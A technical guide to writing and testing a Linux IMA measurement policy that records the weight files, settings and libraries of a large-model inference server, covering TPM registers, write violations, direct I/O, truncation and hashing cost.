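The old rule was changed because it also prevented IMA from recording the command line of a kernel started through kexec. Vorel, in *[LTP] [PATCH] IMA*, made the same change to the sample policy of the Linux Test Project, a collection of kernel tests. A program copied to `/dev/shm` and run from there now leaves a record, which a verifier may not expect after a kernel upgrade. Weights are still excluded because the server opens them as data. Zohar adds in the change description that some custom policies may not need the tmpfs exclusion, depending on the threats they address. Policies copied from older guides usually contain the old rule.

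### A policy for the example host

The policy below assumes that `/srv/models` is a separate volume, that the server runs as user 990, and that its Python packages are in a directory that only root can change. Comments are on their own lines because kernels from before 2025 reject a comment at the end of a rule.

```
# Model volume, any reader
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7a3e-91b4-4f2a-8c66-0e7b1f94d2a8
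# Server reading from memory-backed filesystems
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=990 fsmagic=0x01021994
# Exclusions
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
dont_measure fsmagic=0x64626720
dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994 func=FILE_CHECK
dont_measure fsmagic=0x1cd1
dont_measure fsmagic=0x42494e4d
dont_measure fsmagic=0x73636673
dont_measure fsmagic=0xf97cff8c
dont_measure fsmagic=0x43415d53
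dont_measure fsmagic=0x27e0eb
dont_measure fsmagic=0x63677270
dont_measure fsmagic=0x6e736673
dont_measure fsmagic=0xde5e81e4
# Programs and libraries
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
# Python files and everything else the server reads
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990
# Files root reads
measure func=FILE_CHECK euid=0 mask=^MAY_READ
measure func=FILE_CHECK uid=0 mask=^MAY_READ
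# Kernel modules, firmware, kexec, policy
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
measure func=KEXEC_KERNEL_CHECK
measure func=KEXEC_INITRAMFS_CHECK
measure func=KEXEC_CMDLINE
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA
```

**Model volume.** The first rule covers the weights, tokenizer, chat template and any adapters stored next to them. It comes first so that no exclusion can override it. If someone later added a broad `dont_measure uid=990` below it to skip the server's temporary files, the weights would still be measured. Fs-verity digests would need `digest_type=verity` on this line.

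**Memory-backed files.** The second rule closes most of the tmpfs gap for the server. It uses the form without the caret so that it measures only files opened read-only. PyTorch and NCCL exchange data between processes through files in `/dev/shm`, whose contents change constantly and have no reference value. They normally open these files for reading and writing, so the rule skips them. The rule does measure weights in `/dev/shm`, which loaders normally open for reading only, and compiled GPU code that the server reads back from a tmpfs `/tmp`. It also adds some irrelevant records, such as one for the name-server settings that many distributions keep under `/run`. It still misses weights on tmpfs that a loader opens in `r+` mode.

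The 13 `dont_measure` lines match the current built-in list. In order, they exclude `/proc`, sysfs, debugfs, data files on tmpfs, terminals, the binary-format registry, securityfs, SELinux's and Smack's control files, both versions of control groups, namespace files, and EFI variables. Apart from tmpfs, these filesystems contain kernel interfaces, not stored files. A line without `func=` applies to every hook.

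The two rules for programs and libraries apply to all users. They record the interpreter, the CUDA and PyTorch libraries, and any other program on the machine. Restricting the rules to user 990 would shorten the list, but would leave out any program that root used to alter the server's memory.

The rule for user 990 covers Python source files, bytecode, YAML settings and anything else outside the model volume. It is the rule that reveals an adapter in a home directory. Log files cause little trouble because the server normally opens them only for appending.

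Two rules in the policy measure files that root reads. These include the service definition, which systemd reads before it starts the server, and compressed driver modules, which root's tools read in order to decompress them. The second rule covers processes whose effective user ID is no longer root but whose real user ID still is. These rules add the most noise of any in the policy, because root also reads logs, databases and caches. The IMA documentation warns that files which change often will never have approved hashes. On an SELinux host, putting `dont_measure obj_type=var_log_t` above these rules excludes log files from measurement.

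The MODULE_CHECK and FIRMWARE_CHECK rules record the GPU driver and its firmware. The kexec rules record a replacement kernel before it runs. The POLICY_CHECK and CRITICAL_DATA rules apply to the IMA policy itself.

### A separate register for model records

The `pcr=` option sends the records of one rule to a different TPM register. An administrator could add `pcr=11` to the first rule so that only model files, not package updates or logins, affect that register. If the server always opened the files in the same order, the register would have the same value after every start, and the TPM could release a decryption key only when the register had that value.

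A verifier can't compare the final PCR value with a single precomputed value if the loader opens files in parallel, because the PCR value depends on the order in which the files are measured, and 30 files can be measured in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. Replaying the measurement list works for any order, but it requires the full list, and a verifier who has that can filter the records by path.

Finding a free register is also difficult. The firmware and boot loader use registers 0 to 9, and systemd and the boot tools may use 11 to 15. Software can reset 16 and 23 at any time, so an operator could clear them and extend them with values that match a false list. Registers 17 to 22 belong to a special startup procedure, and ordinary software cannot freely extend them. The kernel doesn't reject a bad choice. The bounds check in *ima policy* depends on the width of a field in the kernel's own data.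 According to the IMA documentation, kernel 6.2.14 accepted values up to 63, while the highest register in a typical TPM is 23. With `pcr=40`, the policy loads normally and the records appear in the list, but the TPM rejects every extension, so the records are unprotected.

According to the documentation, `pcr=` is intended for a boot loader built on Linux. A model server gains little from it, so PCR 10 is the better choice. PCR 10 also contains the `boot_aggregate` record, and some verifier software may check only that PCR.

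### Loading the policy

IMA can receive rules at three points during startup, and a reliable setup uses the first two.

1. The kernel command line selects built-in rules with `ima_policy=tcb`. They apply as soon as IMA starts and cover the earliest programs. Without any `ima_policy=` parameter, the built-in policy is empty.
2. Early user space loads `/etc/ima/ima-policy`. Systemd does this before it starts any services, if its build includes IMA support, which `systemctl --version` indicates with `+IMA`. The custom policy replaces the built-in one, apart from rules that the kernel adds for secure boot. This is why the example policy repeats so many of the built-in lines.
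3. An administrator can load rules on a running system by writing to `/sys/kernel/security/ima/policy`.

The command `cat ima-policy > /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy` passes the rules directly to the kernel. The command `echo /etc/ima/ima-policy > /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy` passes the policy file's full path instead, so the kernel opens the file itself and can check its signature. If an appraisal rule requires signed policies, only the path works. Systemd tries the path first.

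The first custom policy loaded after a boot replaces the built-in rules. Later policies go at the end of the list, but can be loaded only if the kernel was built with `CONFIG_IMA_WRITE_POLICY`. IMA applies the first rule that matches, so an appended `dont_measure` rule cannot override an earlier rule that covers the same file. A corrected rule likewise has no effect while the faulty one above it still matches, so testing a new order requires a reboot.

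A mistake in `/etc/ima/ima-policy`, or an empty file there, can stop the machine from booting. The IMA documentation recommends first loading a new policy through securityfs and checking for errors with `dmesg`. The kernel discards the whole policy if any line is invalid. Rules that use SELinux labels can pass this test and still fail at the next boot if SELinux is off or an update has removed the label.

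Loading a policy has no effect on files that are already open, because reading from an open file or from memory doesn't call FILE_CHECK again. If the server opened its weight files before the administrator loaded the policy, it can answer requests for weeks without IMA recording the weights. Restarting the server makes it open the files again.

### Recording the policy itself

A file's absence from the measurement list is informative only if the policy required that file to be measured. For example, a verifier who finds no adapter in the list needs to know that the policy covered adapters, so the list must include the policy as well.

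A POLICY_CHECK rule measures the policy when the kernel reads it from a path. Under the built-in `tcb` rules, when systemd loads the policy early in boot, IMA adds an ordinary entry to the measurement list with the digest of `/etc/ima/ima-policy`, which the verifier can compare with a reference value. On older kernels, rules written with `cat` or `echo` bypass the hook. The built-in policy would still record a file that root opens with `cat`, but when rules are typed directly into `echo`, there is no file to record. An operator could use `echo` to replace the built-in policy with one that doesn't measure the inference server, and only gaps in the measurement list would suggest the change.

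Two kernel commits of 4 August 2026 let IMA record its own policy. The first makes the kernel record the text that a program writes to the policy file before parsing it, even if the kernel then rejects it. These records are named `ima_policy_written` and require a POLICY_CHECK rule. The second makes the kernel record the complete policy when it takes effect, as `ima_policy_loaded`, through the CRITICAL_DATA hook. If the kernel doesn't require signed policies, its architecture-specific rules request this record automatically.

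Both records contain the text, not just its digest, so a verifier can read the rules directly:

```
awk '$5 ~ /ima_policy_loaded/ {text = $6} END {print text}' \
  /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements |
  xxd -r -p
```

The kernel generates the `ima_policy_loaded` text from the rules in its memory, without the policy file's comments. The text's digest will therefore differ from the file's, so the reference value has to come from a test host with the same kernel.

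Most hosts don't have these commits yet. The IMA changes for Linux 7.1 went in during April 2026. Releases usually come nine or ten weeks apart, which would make the August commits too late for 7.2. The first mainline release to contain them will probably be 7.3, though distributions may add them to older kernels. An administrator can check whether a kernel has them by loading a policy and searching the list for the two names. On a kernel without the commits, the best substitute is to require signed policies and load them by path.

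### Testing the policy

The test should start from a fresh boot, since records from an earlier load remain in the list. Nobody should run `sha256sum` on the model directory first, because that would create the 30 records even if the server loads its weights from somewhere else. The reference values should come from another machine.

Before starting the server, it helps to check the two main rules with small files. Opening a file is enough to make IMA hash all of it, so reading one byte will do:

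```
echo probe > /home/infer/probe.txt
chown 990 /home/infer/probe.txt
sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 /home/infer/probe.txt
sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 /srv/models/chat-70b/config.json
grep -e probe.txt -e config.json \
  /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
```

The first file tests the rule for the account and the second the rule for the volume, although the account rule would also match the second one. Reading `generation_config.json` as an ordinary user other than 990 tests the volume rule alone. After another reboot, the administrator starts the server, sends one request so that files opened on demand appear too, and compares the list with the inventory:

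```
export LC_ALL=C
LIST=/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
DIR=/srv/models/chat-70b
awk -v d="$DIR/" 'index($5, d) == 1 {print $5}' $LIST | sort -u > /root/seen
find $DIR -type f | sort > /root/expected
grep -c 'safetensors$' /root/seen
comm -13 /root/seen /root/expected
```

The count should be 30. The last command prints the files in the directory that have no record. These should only be files the server never opens, such as a licence or a README. `find` lists files without opening them, so it doesn't add records. The measurement list should also contain `/usr/bin/python3`, the CUDA libraries, and many `.py` or `.pyc` files.

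A second run tests whether the policy still covers model files loaded from a different location. The administrator copies a small test model to `/dev/shm`, starts the server from there, and looks for the new paths in the IMA measurement log. If they are missing, someone could also load the 140 GB model from `/dev/shm` without IMA measuring it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
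| Only `boot_aggregate` in the list | No policy is active | Check `/proc/cmdline` and look for `+IMA` in systemd's version output |
| Programs and libraries, but no weights | The built-in policy is still active | Search `dmesg` for a policy update and read the active rules, if the kernel allows it |
| Custom policy active, no weight records | The server started before the policy loaded, or streams its weights from the network | Restart the server; check the model path and loader options |
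| Weight records vanish when the server's account changes | The UUID is wrong, and only the account rule was matching | Compare the rule with `findmnt -no UUID -T /srv/models` |
| Fewer than 30 paths under the model directory | Some entries are links to files elsewhere | Search the list for the link targets |
| 30 weight records before the server has started | A backup or checksum program read the files | Reboot and repeat without it |
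| The same path with two digests | The file changed between two opens | Find out who wrote to it; mount the volume read-only |
| "Invalid argument" when loading | A typing error, an incomplete UUID, an unknown label, or a keyword the kernel is too old for | Read `dmesg` and correct the line |
| "Permission denied" when loading | The kernel requires a signed policy | Sign the file and load it by path |
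| A corrected rule has no effect | The kernel appended it below the faulty one | Reboot with the corrected file |
| Records with a PCR index other than 10 don't replay | `pcr=` selects a register the TPM won't extend | Remove the option |
| Thousands of records for logs and caches | The rules for root's reads | Exclude these files by label, above the rules for root |

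## What happens when a weight file is opened and mapped into memory

The policy for the example host measures weights with FILE_CHECK, although the server maps them into memory and IMA has a separate hook for mapping. The kernel source shows why FILE_CHECK is the right choice and when a record reliably describes the bytes that reach the GPU. That reliability depends on what other programs do to the file and how the server reads it.

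### From open() to the record

When the server opens weight file 7, it waits inside the `open()` call until IMA has finished. *ima_main.c* does most of this work in one function, `process_measurement`. On the example host, the sequence is as follows.

1. The filesystem opens the file. The kernel then calls `security_file_post_open`, where security modules can examine a newly opened file, and this runs IMA's function `ima_file_check`.
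2. `process_measurement` skips anything that isn't a regular file, such as a device, and looks up the policy. The rule for the model volume matches, so IMA has to measure the file into PCR 10.
3. IMA locks the file's inode (the kernel's in-memory object for the file), checks whether a program has the file open for writing, and releases the lock.
4. IMA takes another lock, on its own notes about the file, and looks for a cached result. If there is one, it skips the next four steps.
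5. IMA reads the file's `security.ima` attribute, if it has one, and chooses the hash algorithm.
6. IMA notes the filesystem's change counter for the file, then reads the file from beginning to end and hashes it.
7. IMA builds the record and appends it to the measurement list, unless the list already contains an identical one.
8. The kernel extends PCR 10 with the hash of the record.
9. `open()` returns, and the server receives a file descriptor, the number it uses to refer to the open file.

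The lock in step 4 matters on a machine with several GPUs, where the worker processes, one per GPU, often open the same weight files. If eight workers open file 7 at once, one hashes it while the other seven wait and then find the cached result, so the measurement list gains only one record.

Because of step 5, the record may use a different hash algorithm from the verifier's reference values. If the operator signed the weights with a tool that uses SHA-512, the attribute specifies SHA-512, and the record contains a `sha512:` digest that matches no SHA-256 reference value. An administrator can also set the attribute to a weak algorithm such as SHA-1, for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same digest. A verifier should therefore reject any algorithm it doesn't expect.

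In step 6, IMA deliberately saves the change counter before it starts hashing (Zohar, *ima_api.c*). If a program changes the file during the hash, the saved counter will be out of date, and IMA can detect the difference later.

Under a `measure` rule, `open()` succeeds even if the measurement fails. If the disk returns a read error during step 6, IMA writes a message to the audit log, adds no record and still lets the server open the file. If the TPM fails in step 8, the code in *ima_queue.c* leaves the record in the list and prints "Error Communicating to TPM chip" to the kernel log. Because that record never reached the register, replaying the full list fails until the next reboot.

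### Why the mmap hook ignores weights

A program can access a file's content in two ways. With `read()`, the kernel copies bytes from the page cache, where it keeps file content in memory, into the program's buffer. With `mmap()`, the kernel reserves a range of addresses in the program's memory and associates it with the file, without copying anything. When the program first uses an address in that range, the processor interrupts it, and the kernel maps the matching 4 KiB page of the page cache to that address. If the page isn't in memory yet, the kernel reads it from storage first.

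Mapping suits weights because it avoids a second copy in main memory. A program that reads all 140 GB into its own buffers may temporarily need 280 GB, with one copy in the page cache and one in the buffers. Processes that map the same file can also share its pages.

Each mapping has permissions for reading, writing and executing. A compiled library needs an executable mapping because the processor runs the instructions in it. Weights are numbers, so a loader asks for a readable mapping. Some loaders ask for a private writable one, which gives the process its own copy of any page it changes, but a loader has no reason to make weights executable. The difference is visible in `/proc/PID/maps` while the server is loading:

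```
7f21c4000000-7f22dc800000 r--p 00000000 103:02 1311 /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
7f2a10028000-7f2a101b0000 r-xp 00028000 103:01 9120 /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libc.so.6
```

The `x` in the second line marks an executable mapping. In Sailer and colleagues' code, the function behind MMAP_CHECK tests for this permission and returns immediately if it is missing. The Linux kernel's policy description also lists the hook under its older name, FILE_MMAP.

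An administrator who knows that the server maps its weights might still write this policy:

```
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
# Intended for the mapped weights
measure func=MMAP_CHECK fsuuid=5d0c7a3e-91b4-4f2a-8c66-0e7b1f94d2a8
```

The kernel accepts it without an error. After the server has loaded all 140 GB, the list looks like this, with invented digests and most of the libraries left out:

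```
10 3fa9…c210 ima-ng sha256:b81d…4e07 boot_aggregate
10 e6c4…8b1f ima-ng sha256:27f0…a93c /usr/bin/python3.12
10 0d75…13ee ima-ng sha256:94ac…5d28 /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libc.so.6
10 b29e…f640 ima-ng sha256:6e13…07bb /opt/infer/lib/libtorch_cuda.so
```

The measurement list contains no entry for a weight file, tokenizer or chat template. Adding `mask=MAY_READ` to the last rule doesn't help, because the hook always reports the access as `MAY_EXEC`, so the rule loads but never matches. The correct rule uses `FILE_CHECK`, because a program has to open a file before it can map it.

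The one exception is that MMAP_CHECK can measure weights under READ_IMPLIES_EXEC, a Linux compatibility setting for old programs that makes readable mappings executable as well. This happens because MMAP_CHECK checks the permissions the kernel will actually apply, and it can mislead someone testing a policy. A related hook, MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT, checks the permissions the program requested, so it would still ignore the weights.

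FILE_CHECK also covers a file that a program maps as data and later makes executable with `mprotect()`. IMA can't measure the file at that later point because of the order in which the kernel takes its locks, as Sailer and colleagues explain in a comment. IMA refuses the change if the policy has an `appraise` rule for mapped files, but if the policy has only `measure` rules, IMA allows the change and adds nothing to the measurement list. The content is already in the list if FILE_CHECK measured the file when the program opened it.

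### When another program is writing to the file

A file's hash is meaningful only if the file doesn't change while IMA reads it or while the server uses it. IMA doesn't prevent other programs from writing to the file, but it records a violation in two situations, whose names come from the audit log.

| Name | Order of events | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `open_writers` | A program has the file open for writing, and a measured reader opens it | The hash may cover a half-written file |
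| `ToMToU` (time of measure, time of use) | A measured reader has the file open, and a program opens it for writing | The hash may describe content that the reader no longer gets |

If the policy contains at least one `measure` rule, IMA checks every program that opens a regular file for writing, whether or not the program matches a rule. A download run under an administrator's own account can therefore cause a violation on the model volume.

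Suppose `wget` is still writing weight file 30 when the server starts. IMA records the violation and then carries on with the normal measurement, so the list gains two records:

```
10 0000…0000 ima-ng sha256:0000…0000 /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00030-of-00030.safetensors
10 51be…77d0 ima-ng sha256:c40a…98f3 /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00030-of-00030.safetensors
```

The digest in the second record covers the part of the file that was on disk at the time. After the download finishes, restarting the server adds a third record with the correct digest. A verifier who sees all three records can't tell which content the running server has loaded. The simplest fix is to reboot the host and load the model again.

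For a violation, the kernel doesn't extend the register with the zeros that appear in the list. It uses a value in which every byte is 0xFF, which in the SHA-256 bank means 32 such bytes:

P_new = H(P_old || FF FF … FF)

A verifier's replay program must make the same substitution, or it will report a mismatch at the first violation and every record after it. Because the substituted value is known, a verifier can still replay the list and check the other files, although Zohar's comment in the source describes the substitution as invalidating the PCR. The violation always goes into IMA's default register, even if the file's rule has a `pcr=` option.

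The default record format doesn't show which of the two violations occurred, and neither does the record's position in the list. A writer can open a 4.7 GB file without waiting for IMA to finish hashing it, so a `ToMToU` violation can appear before the file's own record. The audit log gives the cause. In an example from the IMA documentation, `grep` reads the audit log while the logging service is writing to it, and the resulting entry contains `cause=open_writers` and `comm="grep"`. The `comm` field identifies the reader for this violation and the writer for `ToMToU`. To find a writer that already had the file open when the reader opened it, an administrator can run `fuser -v` on the file while the writer is still active.

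IMA records an `open_writers` violation only once for a file until the last writer has closed it, and a `ToMToU` violation only once after each measured open. A single recorded violation may therefore represent many writes.

A program that opens a weight file in `r+` mode can change it after IMA measures it without triggering either violation, as long as no other program has the file open. The kernel counts the program as a writer and not as a reader, and IMA adds an ordinary record. Mounting the model volume read-only prevents this and both violations.

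### How long a mapping counts as a reader

Many loaders close the file descriptor as soon as they have mapped the file, but IMA still treats the server as a reader. Each mapping holds a reference to the kernel's internal structure for the open file, and the kernel lowers the reader count only when it frees that structure. If a program opens weight file 7 for writing while the mapping exists, IMA records a `ToMToU` violation even though the server has already closed its descriptor.

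An administrator can confirm this on a particular kernel with the small test file from the policy test. The first command maps the file, closes the file descriptor and waits. It needs Python 3.13 or later, because older versions keep a hidden duplicate of the descriptor open, which would invalidate the test.

```
sudo -u '#990' python3 - <<'EOF'
import mmap, time
f = open("/home/infer/probe.txt", "rb")
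m = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0, access=mmap.ACCESS_READ, trackfd=False)
f.close()
time.sleep(120)
EOF
```

During the two minutes, these commands in a second terminal open the file for writing without changing it, and print IMA's count of violations before and after:

```
sudo cat /sys/kernel/security/ima/violations
sudo sh -c ': >> /home/infer/probe.txt'
sudo cat /sys/kernel/security/ima/violations
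```

If nothing else on the machine causes a violation in the meantime, the count should rise by one.

A conversion script that maps its output file for writing likewise counts as a writer until it removes the mapping or exits, even if it has closed the file.

How long the server counts as a reader depends on where it keeps the weights. Loading may take a minute, after which a server that copies the weights to the GPU can drop its mappings. A later write to the file causes no violation and doesn't affect the weights on the GPU. When llama.cpp runs a mapped model on the CPU, it reads weights from the mapping for every token, so it remains a reader for as long as it runs.

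### Replacing a weight file safely

Most violations on a model volume come from a download or copy that writes directly to the final file name. `wget`, `curl -o` and `rsync --inplace` work this way. Without `--inplace`, `rsync` writes to a temporary name and renames the file at the end.

Overwriting a file in place is also dangerous for the server. A mapping refers to the file's pages in memory, so a server still using the mapping can read a mixture of old and new weights. If the copying program first truncates the file to zero length, as `cp` does, the server can crash when it accesses a page that no longer exists.

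The cure is to write the new file under a temporary name on the same filesystem, close it, rename it, and only then load it:

```
D=/srv/models/chat-70b
F=model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
sha256sum /mnt/incoming/$F
cp /mnt/incoming/$F $D/.$F.new
sync -f $D
mv $D/.$F.new $D/$F
systemctl restart inference
```

The rename changes only which file the name refers to. A running server keeps its mapping of the old file, which stays on disk until the server releases it, so replacing a whole model this way requires disk space for two copies. When the server restarts, it opens the new file, which is complete and which no program is writing to.

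The checksum command comes before the copy because the policy measures any read from the model volume, so running `sha256sum` on the temporary file would add a record under the temporary name. IMA keeps its cached result with the inode, which doesn't change when a file is renamed. When the server later opened the file under its proper name, IMA would find the cached result and add no new record. The measurement list would then show the right digest next to the path `.model-00007-of-00030.safetensors.new`, and a verifier who searches by path would conclude that weight file 7 was missing. Running `sync` on the temporary file would cause the same problem, because `sync` opens the file for reading. Running `sync -f` on the directory flushes the whole filesystem to disk without opening any weight file.

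### Truncation

When the last writer closes a file after a normal write, IMA compares the filesystem's change counter with the value it saved before hashing. If they differ, IMA discards its cached result and measures the file again at the next open.

The `truncate()` system call gets around this check because it changes a file's length by path, without opening the file, so no writer ever closes it. A shortened weight file would normally fail to load, but a shortened text file can remain valid. If the server's YAML settings end with a line that limits what clients may request, someone could cut off that line after IMA has measured the file. The server would read the shorter version at its next start, but the measurement list would still contain only the original digest.

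A Linux kernel commit dated 4 August 2026 connects IMA to two more hooks, `file_truncate` and `path_truncate`. IMA now discards its cached result as soon as a program requests to truncate a file, and measures the file at the next access. Zohar marked the change for the stable kernels, so it may reach older releases through regular updates.

### Pages the kernel reads twice

IMA hashes a file by reading it through the page cache, and a mapping of the file uses the same cached pages. As long as those pages stay in memory and no one writes to them, the server reads the bytes that IMA hashed.

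The kernel may drop an unchanged page at any time to free memory, because it can read the page from storage again when a program needs it. An ordinary file hash doesn't cover that second read. IMA hashed the file when the server opened it, and the single digest for all 4.7 GB can't be used to check one 4 KiB page. If the storage returns different bytes, the server uses them, and the measurement list stays the same. IMA doesn't record a violation either, because no write to the file went through the kernel.

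On a host with 512 GB of memory, the 140 GB model fits in the page cache, so second reads should be rare during loading. They are unavoidable if the same host opens a 1 TB model stored as a single GGUF file. IMA reads the whole terabyte before `open()` returns, but at most 512 GB of it can still be in memory. The server must therefore read at least 488 GB again, and nothing checks the data from that second read. Splitting the model into smaller files helps if the loader finishes each one before opening the next.

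The second read can return different bytes from the first if the party under suspicion controls the storage. A cloud provider typically supplies the virtual disk of a confidential virtual machine, and encrypting the machine's memory doesn't stop the provider from changing what the disk returns. Published research has shown that this kind of gap between measurement and use can defeat IMA. A GPU server is at risk only until it has copied its weights out of the mapping, but a server that computes from the mapping is at risk for as long as the process runs.

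Locking the mapped pages in memory with `mlock()` prevents later rereads, but pages can still be reread between the hash and the lock. fs-verity is the more complete remedy because it makes the kernel check each block as it reads it.

### Loaders that bypass the page cache

Some loaders, such as llama.cpp in its `dio` load mode, open weight files with the flag `O_DIRECT`, which asks the kernel to move data straight from storage into the program's buffer. This avoids filling the page cache with a model that the server reads only once.

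IMA doesn't hash a file through such an open. In a mailing-list discussion of the Linux kernel's *[PATCH v4 2/5] ima*, an IMA developer gives locking and the updating of the file hash as the two reasons. IMA still adds a record, with zeros where the digest should be:

```
10 a83c…19e2 ima-ng sha256:0000…0000 /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
```

This looks similar to a violation, but the template hash in the second column isn't zero.

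| Event | Template hash in the list | File digest in the list | Value that extends the PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal measurement | Ordinary value | Digest of the file | Hash of the record |
| Violation | Zeros | Zeros | 0xFF in every byte |
| Open with `O_DIRECT` | Ordinary value | Zeros | Hash of the record |

A list of 30 records with a zero digest replays correctly against the quote, and a script that only counts paths would pass it. The list proves that the server opened 30 files with the expected names, but not what the files contained. A verifier therefore has to treat a zero digest as a failed measurement.

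The Linux kernel's *[PATCH v5 1/4] ima* introduced this record by treating a direct open as a failure that may be temporary. IMA doesn't mark the file as measured, so a later open without the flag produces a second record with the real digest. Before that change, a direct load left no record in the list. The audit log describes the failure as `failed(directio)`.

The policy option `permit_directio`, added in an earlier Linux kernel commit, affects only whether the program gets access to the file. It never makes IMA compute a hash.

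| Matching rule | Without `permit_directio` | With `permit_directio` |
|---|---|---|
| `measure` | The open succeeds; the record has a zero digest | The same |
| `appraise`, enforced | "Permission denied" | The open succeeds without a check |

The option therefore has no use in a policy that only measures. In a policy that also appraises, it lets a server load weights with a wrong or missing signature, as long as the server opens them with `O_DIRECT`. Leaving it out is safer, because the server then fails to start and the administrator finds out that the loader uses `O_DIRECT`.

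The best fix is to choose a load mode that uses mapping or ordinary reads. If the operator needs direct I/O for speed, the start script can first read one byte of each weight file with an ordinary read. IMA then hashes the file, and the server's later direct open uses the cached result and adds no zero record. This workaround gives weaker evidence than a mapping, because the server reads the data from storage again after IMA hashes it. All 140 GB are therefore exposed to substitution, whereas with a mapping only dropped pages are.

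To find out whether a loader uses the flag, an administrator can start the server once under `strace`, a tool that prints a program's system calls:

```
strace -f -e trace=openat,fcntl -o /root/trace.txt vllm serve /srv/models/chat-70b
grep O_DIRECT /root/trace.txt
```

The trace includes `fcntl` because a program can open a file normally and set `O_DIRECT` later. IMA then records a correct digest, but the server may read every byte directly from storage after the measurement.

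## The cost of hashing very large files, at the first open and later

IMA hashes a weight file inside the server's call to `open()`, so the server can't start reading the file until the kernel has read all of it. The delay is usually too short to notice for programs and configuration files, but it can exceed a minute for the 140 GB model. On some storage layouts, the kernel rehashes the file every time a process opens it.

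### Estimating the delay

One processor core hashes the file from beginning to end while the kernel fetches the next part from storage. The slower of these two activities sets the pace:

T ≈ S / min(r, h) + t

Here S is the file size, r is the storage read rate, h is the hashing rate of one core, and t is the time the TPM takes to extend its register.

The hash rate depends mostly on whether the processor has instructions for SHA-256. In *crypto*, a message to the Linux kernel's developers, Biggers (2025) reports that an Arm chip hashed 4,096-byte inputs at 1,864 MB/s with its SHA-256 instructions and at 358 MB/s with generic C code. IMA usually passes data to the hash function in pieces of that size, so these figures are a fair guide to its speed on that chip. In a later test, reported in *drivers/crypto*, Biggers (2026) hashed 50,000 inputs of the same size on a Qualcomm development board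 in 0.10 seconds, or about 2 GB/s.

The times in the next table are calculated from the 2025 rates, not measured. They assume either a local drive that reads at 7 GB/s or a network disk that reads at 0.5 GB/s, and they leave out the time the TPM takes.

| What the server opens | Local drive, SHA-256 instructions | Local drive, generic C code | Network disk, SHA-256 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
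| One 4.7 GB file | 2.5 s | 13 s | 9.4 s |
| 140 GB in 30 files, one at a time | 75 s | 6.5 min | 4.7 min |
| 140 GB in 30 files, eight at a time | 20 s | 52 s | 4.7 min |
| 1 TB in one file | 9 min | 47 min | 33 min |
| 1 TB in 4.7 GB files, eight at a time | 2.4 min | 6 min | 33 min |

Eight cores with SHA-256 instructions could together hash 14.9 GB/s, twice what the local drive delivers, so the drive limits the parallel cases in the first column. Extra cores don't speed up hashing from the network disk.

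Biesheuvel (2025) points out in *crypto* that CPU hash rates can multiply with the number of cores, but for IMA this applies only to separate files. SHA-256 works serially, block by block, as a developer quoted in *crypto* (2025) describes it. It carries a 32-byte state from each 64-byte block to the next, so a second core can't start in the middle of a file without the result for everything before it. A 1 TB model in a single GGUF file therefore takes nine minutes to hash whether the machine has one core or 128.

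A single hash doesn't keep one core fully busy. In *lib/crypto*, Biggers added code for x86 processors that alternates between two SHA-256 hashes on the same core. Throughput rose by 98 percent on an AMD Zen 4 server chip and by 38 percent on Intel's Sapphire Rapids. The method needs two independent messages, such as the file blocks that fs-verity hashes separately, so it doesn't speed up IMA's ordinary file hash.

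These tests don't cover SHA-512, which can be faster or slower than SHA-256 depending on the processor. SHA-512 processes 128 bytes in 80 rounds of computation, while SHA-256 processes 64 bytes in 64 rounds. Because it handles more data per round, SHA-512 is usually faster in ordinary 64-bit code on processors without SHA-256 instructions, such as Intel's Cascade Lake. SHA-256 is usually faster on processors that have instructions for it but not for SHA-512.

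The TPM adds little to the time it takes to measure weights. If an extension takes 10 milliseconds, 30 weight files add 0.3 seconds. The same TPM would add 50 seconds for 5,000 small Python files, so a slow start isn't always due to the model.

The formula also assumes that the kernel reads far enough ahead to keep the hashing core busy. Without read-ahead, the reading and hashing times would add up, and the 140 GB model would take 95 seconds from the local drive instead of 75. Too little read-ahead slows network disks most because each request takes longer. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, ran servers from network disks and found it critical to raise the read-ahead size from the default 128 KB to 8 MB. On most Linux systems, an administrator can do this by writing 8192 to `read_ahead_kb` in the disk's `queue` directory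 under `/sys/block`.

### Which processes have to wait

While a process waits in `open()`, an ordinary termination signal has no effect on it. If the server opens its weights on the thread that answers health checks, a cluster manager may treat the server as failed and restart it, and the restart may be delayed in the same way.

Because IMA's lock lets only one worker at a time hash a given file, extra workers may not shorten startup. If eight workers each open all 30 files in the same order, hashing still takes about 75 seconds in total, even with eight cores available. The workers would have to start with different files to share the work.

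The waiting workers appear in state `D` in `ps`, which normally suggests a storage fault. Many kernels log a warning when a process has been in that state for more than 120 seconds. With a 1 TB model in one file, seven of the eight workers would trigger the warning on a healthy machine, and a host that treats such warnings as fatal would reboot during loading. Timeouts in the server can also interrupt loading. PyTorch's communication between GPUs times out after 10 minutes by default, which leaves little margin if one worker waits nine minutes for a file while the others wait for that worker.

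### What hashing leaves in the page cache

Only part of the hashing time is extra, because the server would have had to read the weights from storage anyway, and IMA's read leaves them in the page cache.

IMA adds more loading time when the storage is faster. If the server copies weights from the page cache to its GPUs at 10 GB/s, copying 140 GB takes 14 seconds. Loading from the network disk then takes 280 seconds without IMA and about 294 with it. Loading from the local drive takes 20 seconds without IMA and about 89 with it if the server opens one file at a time.

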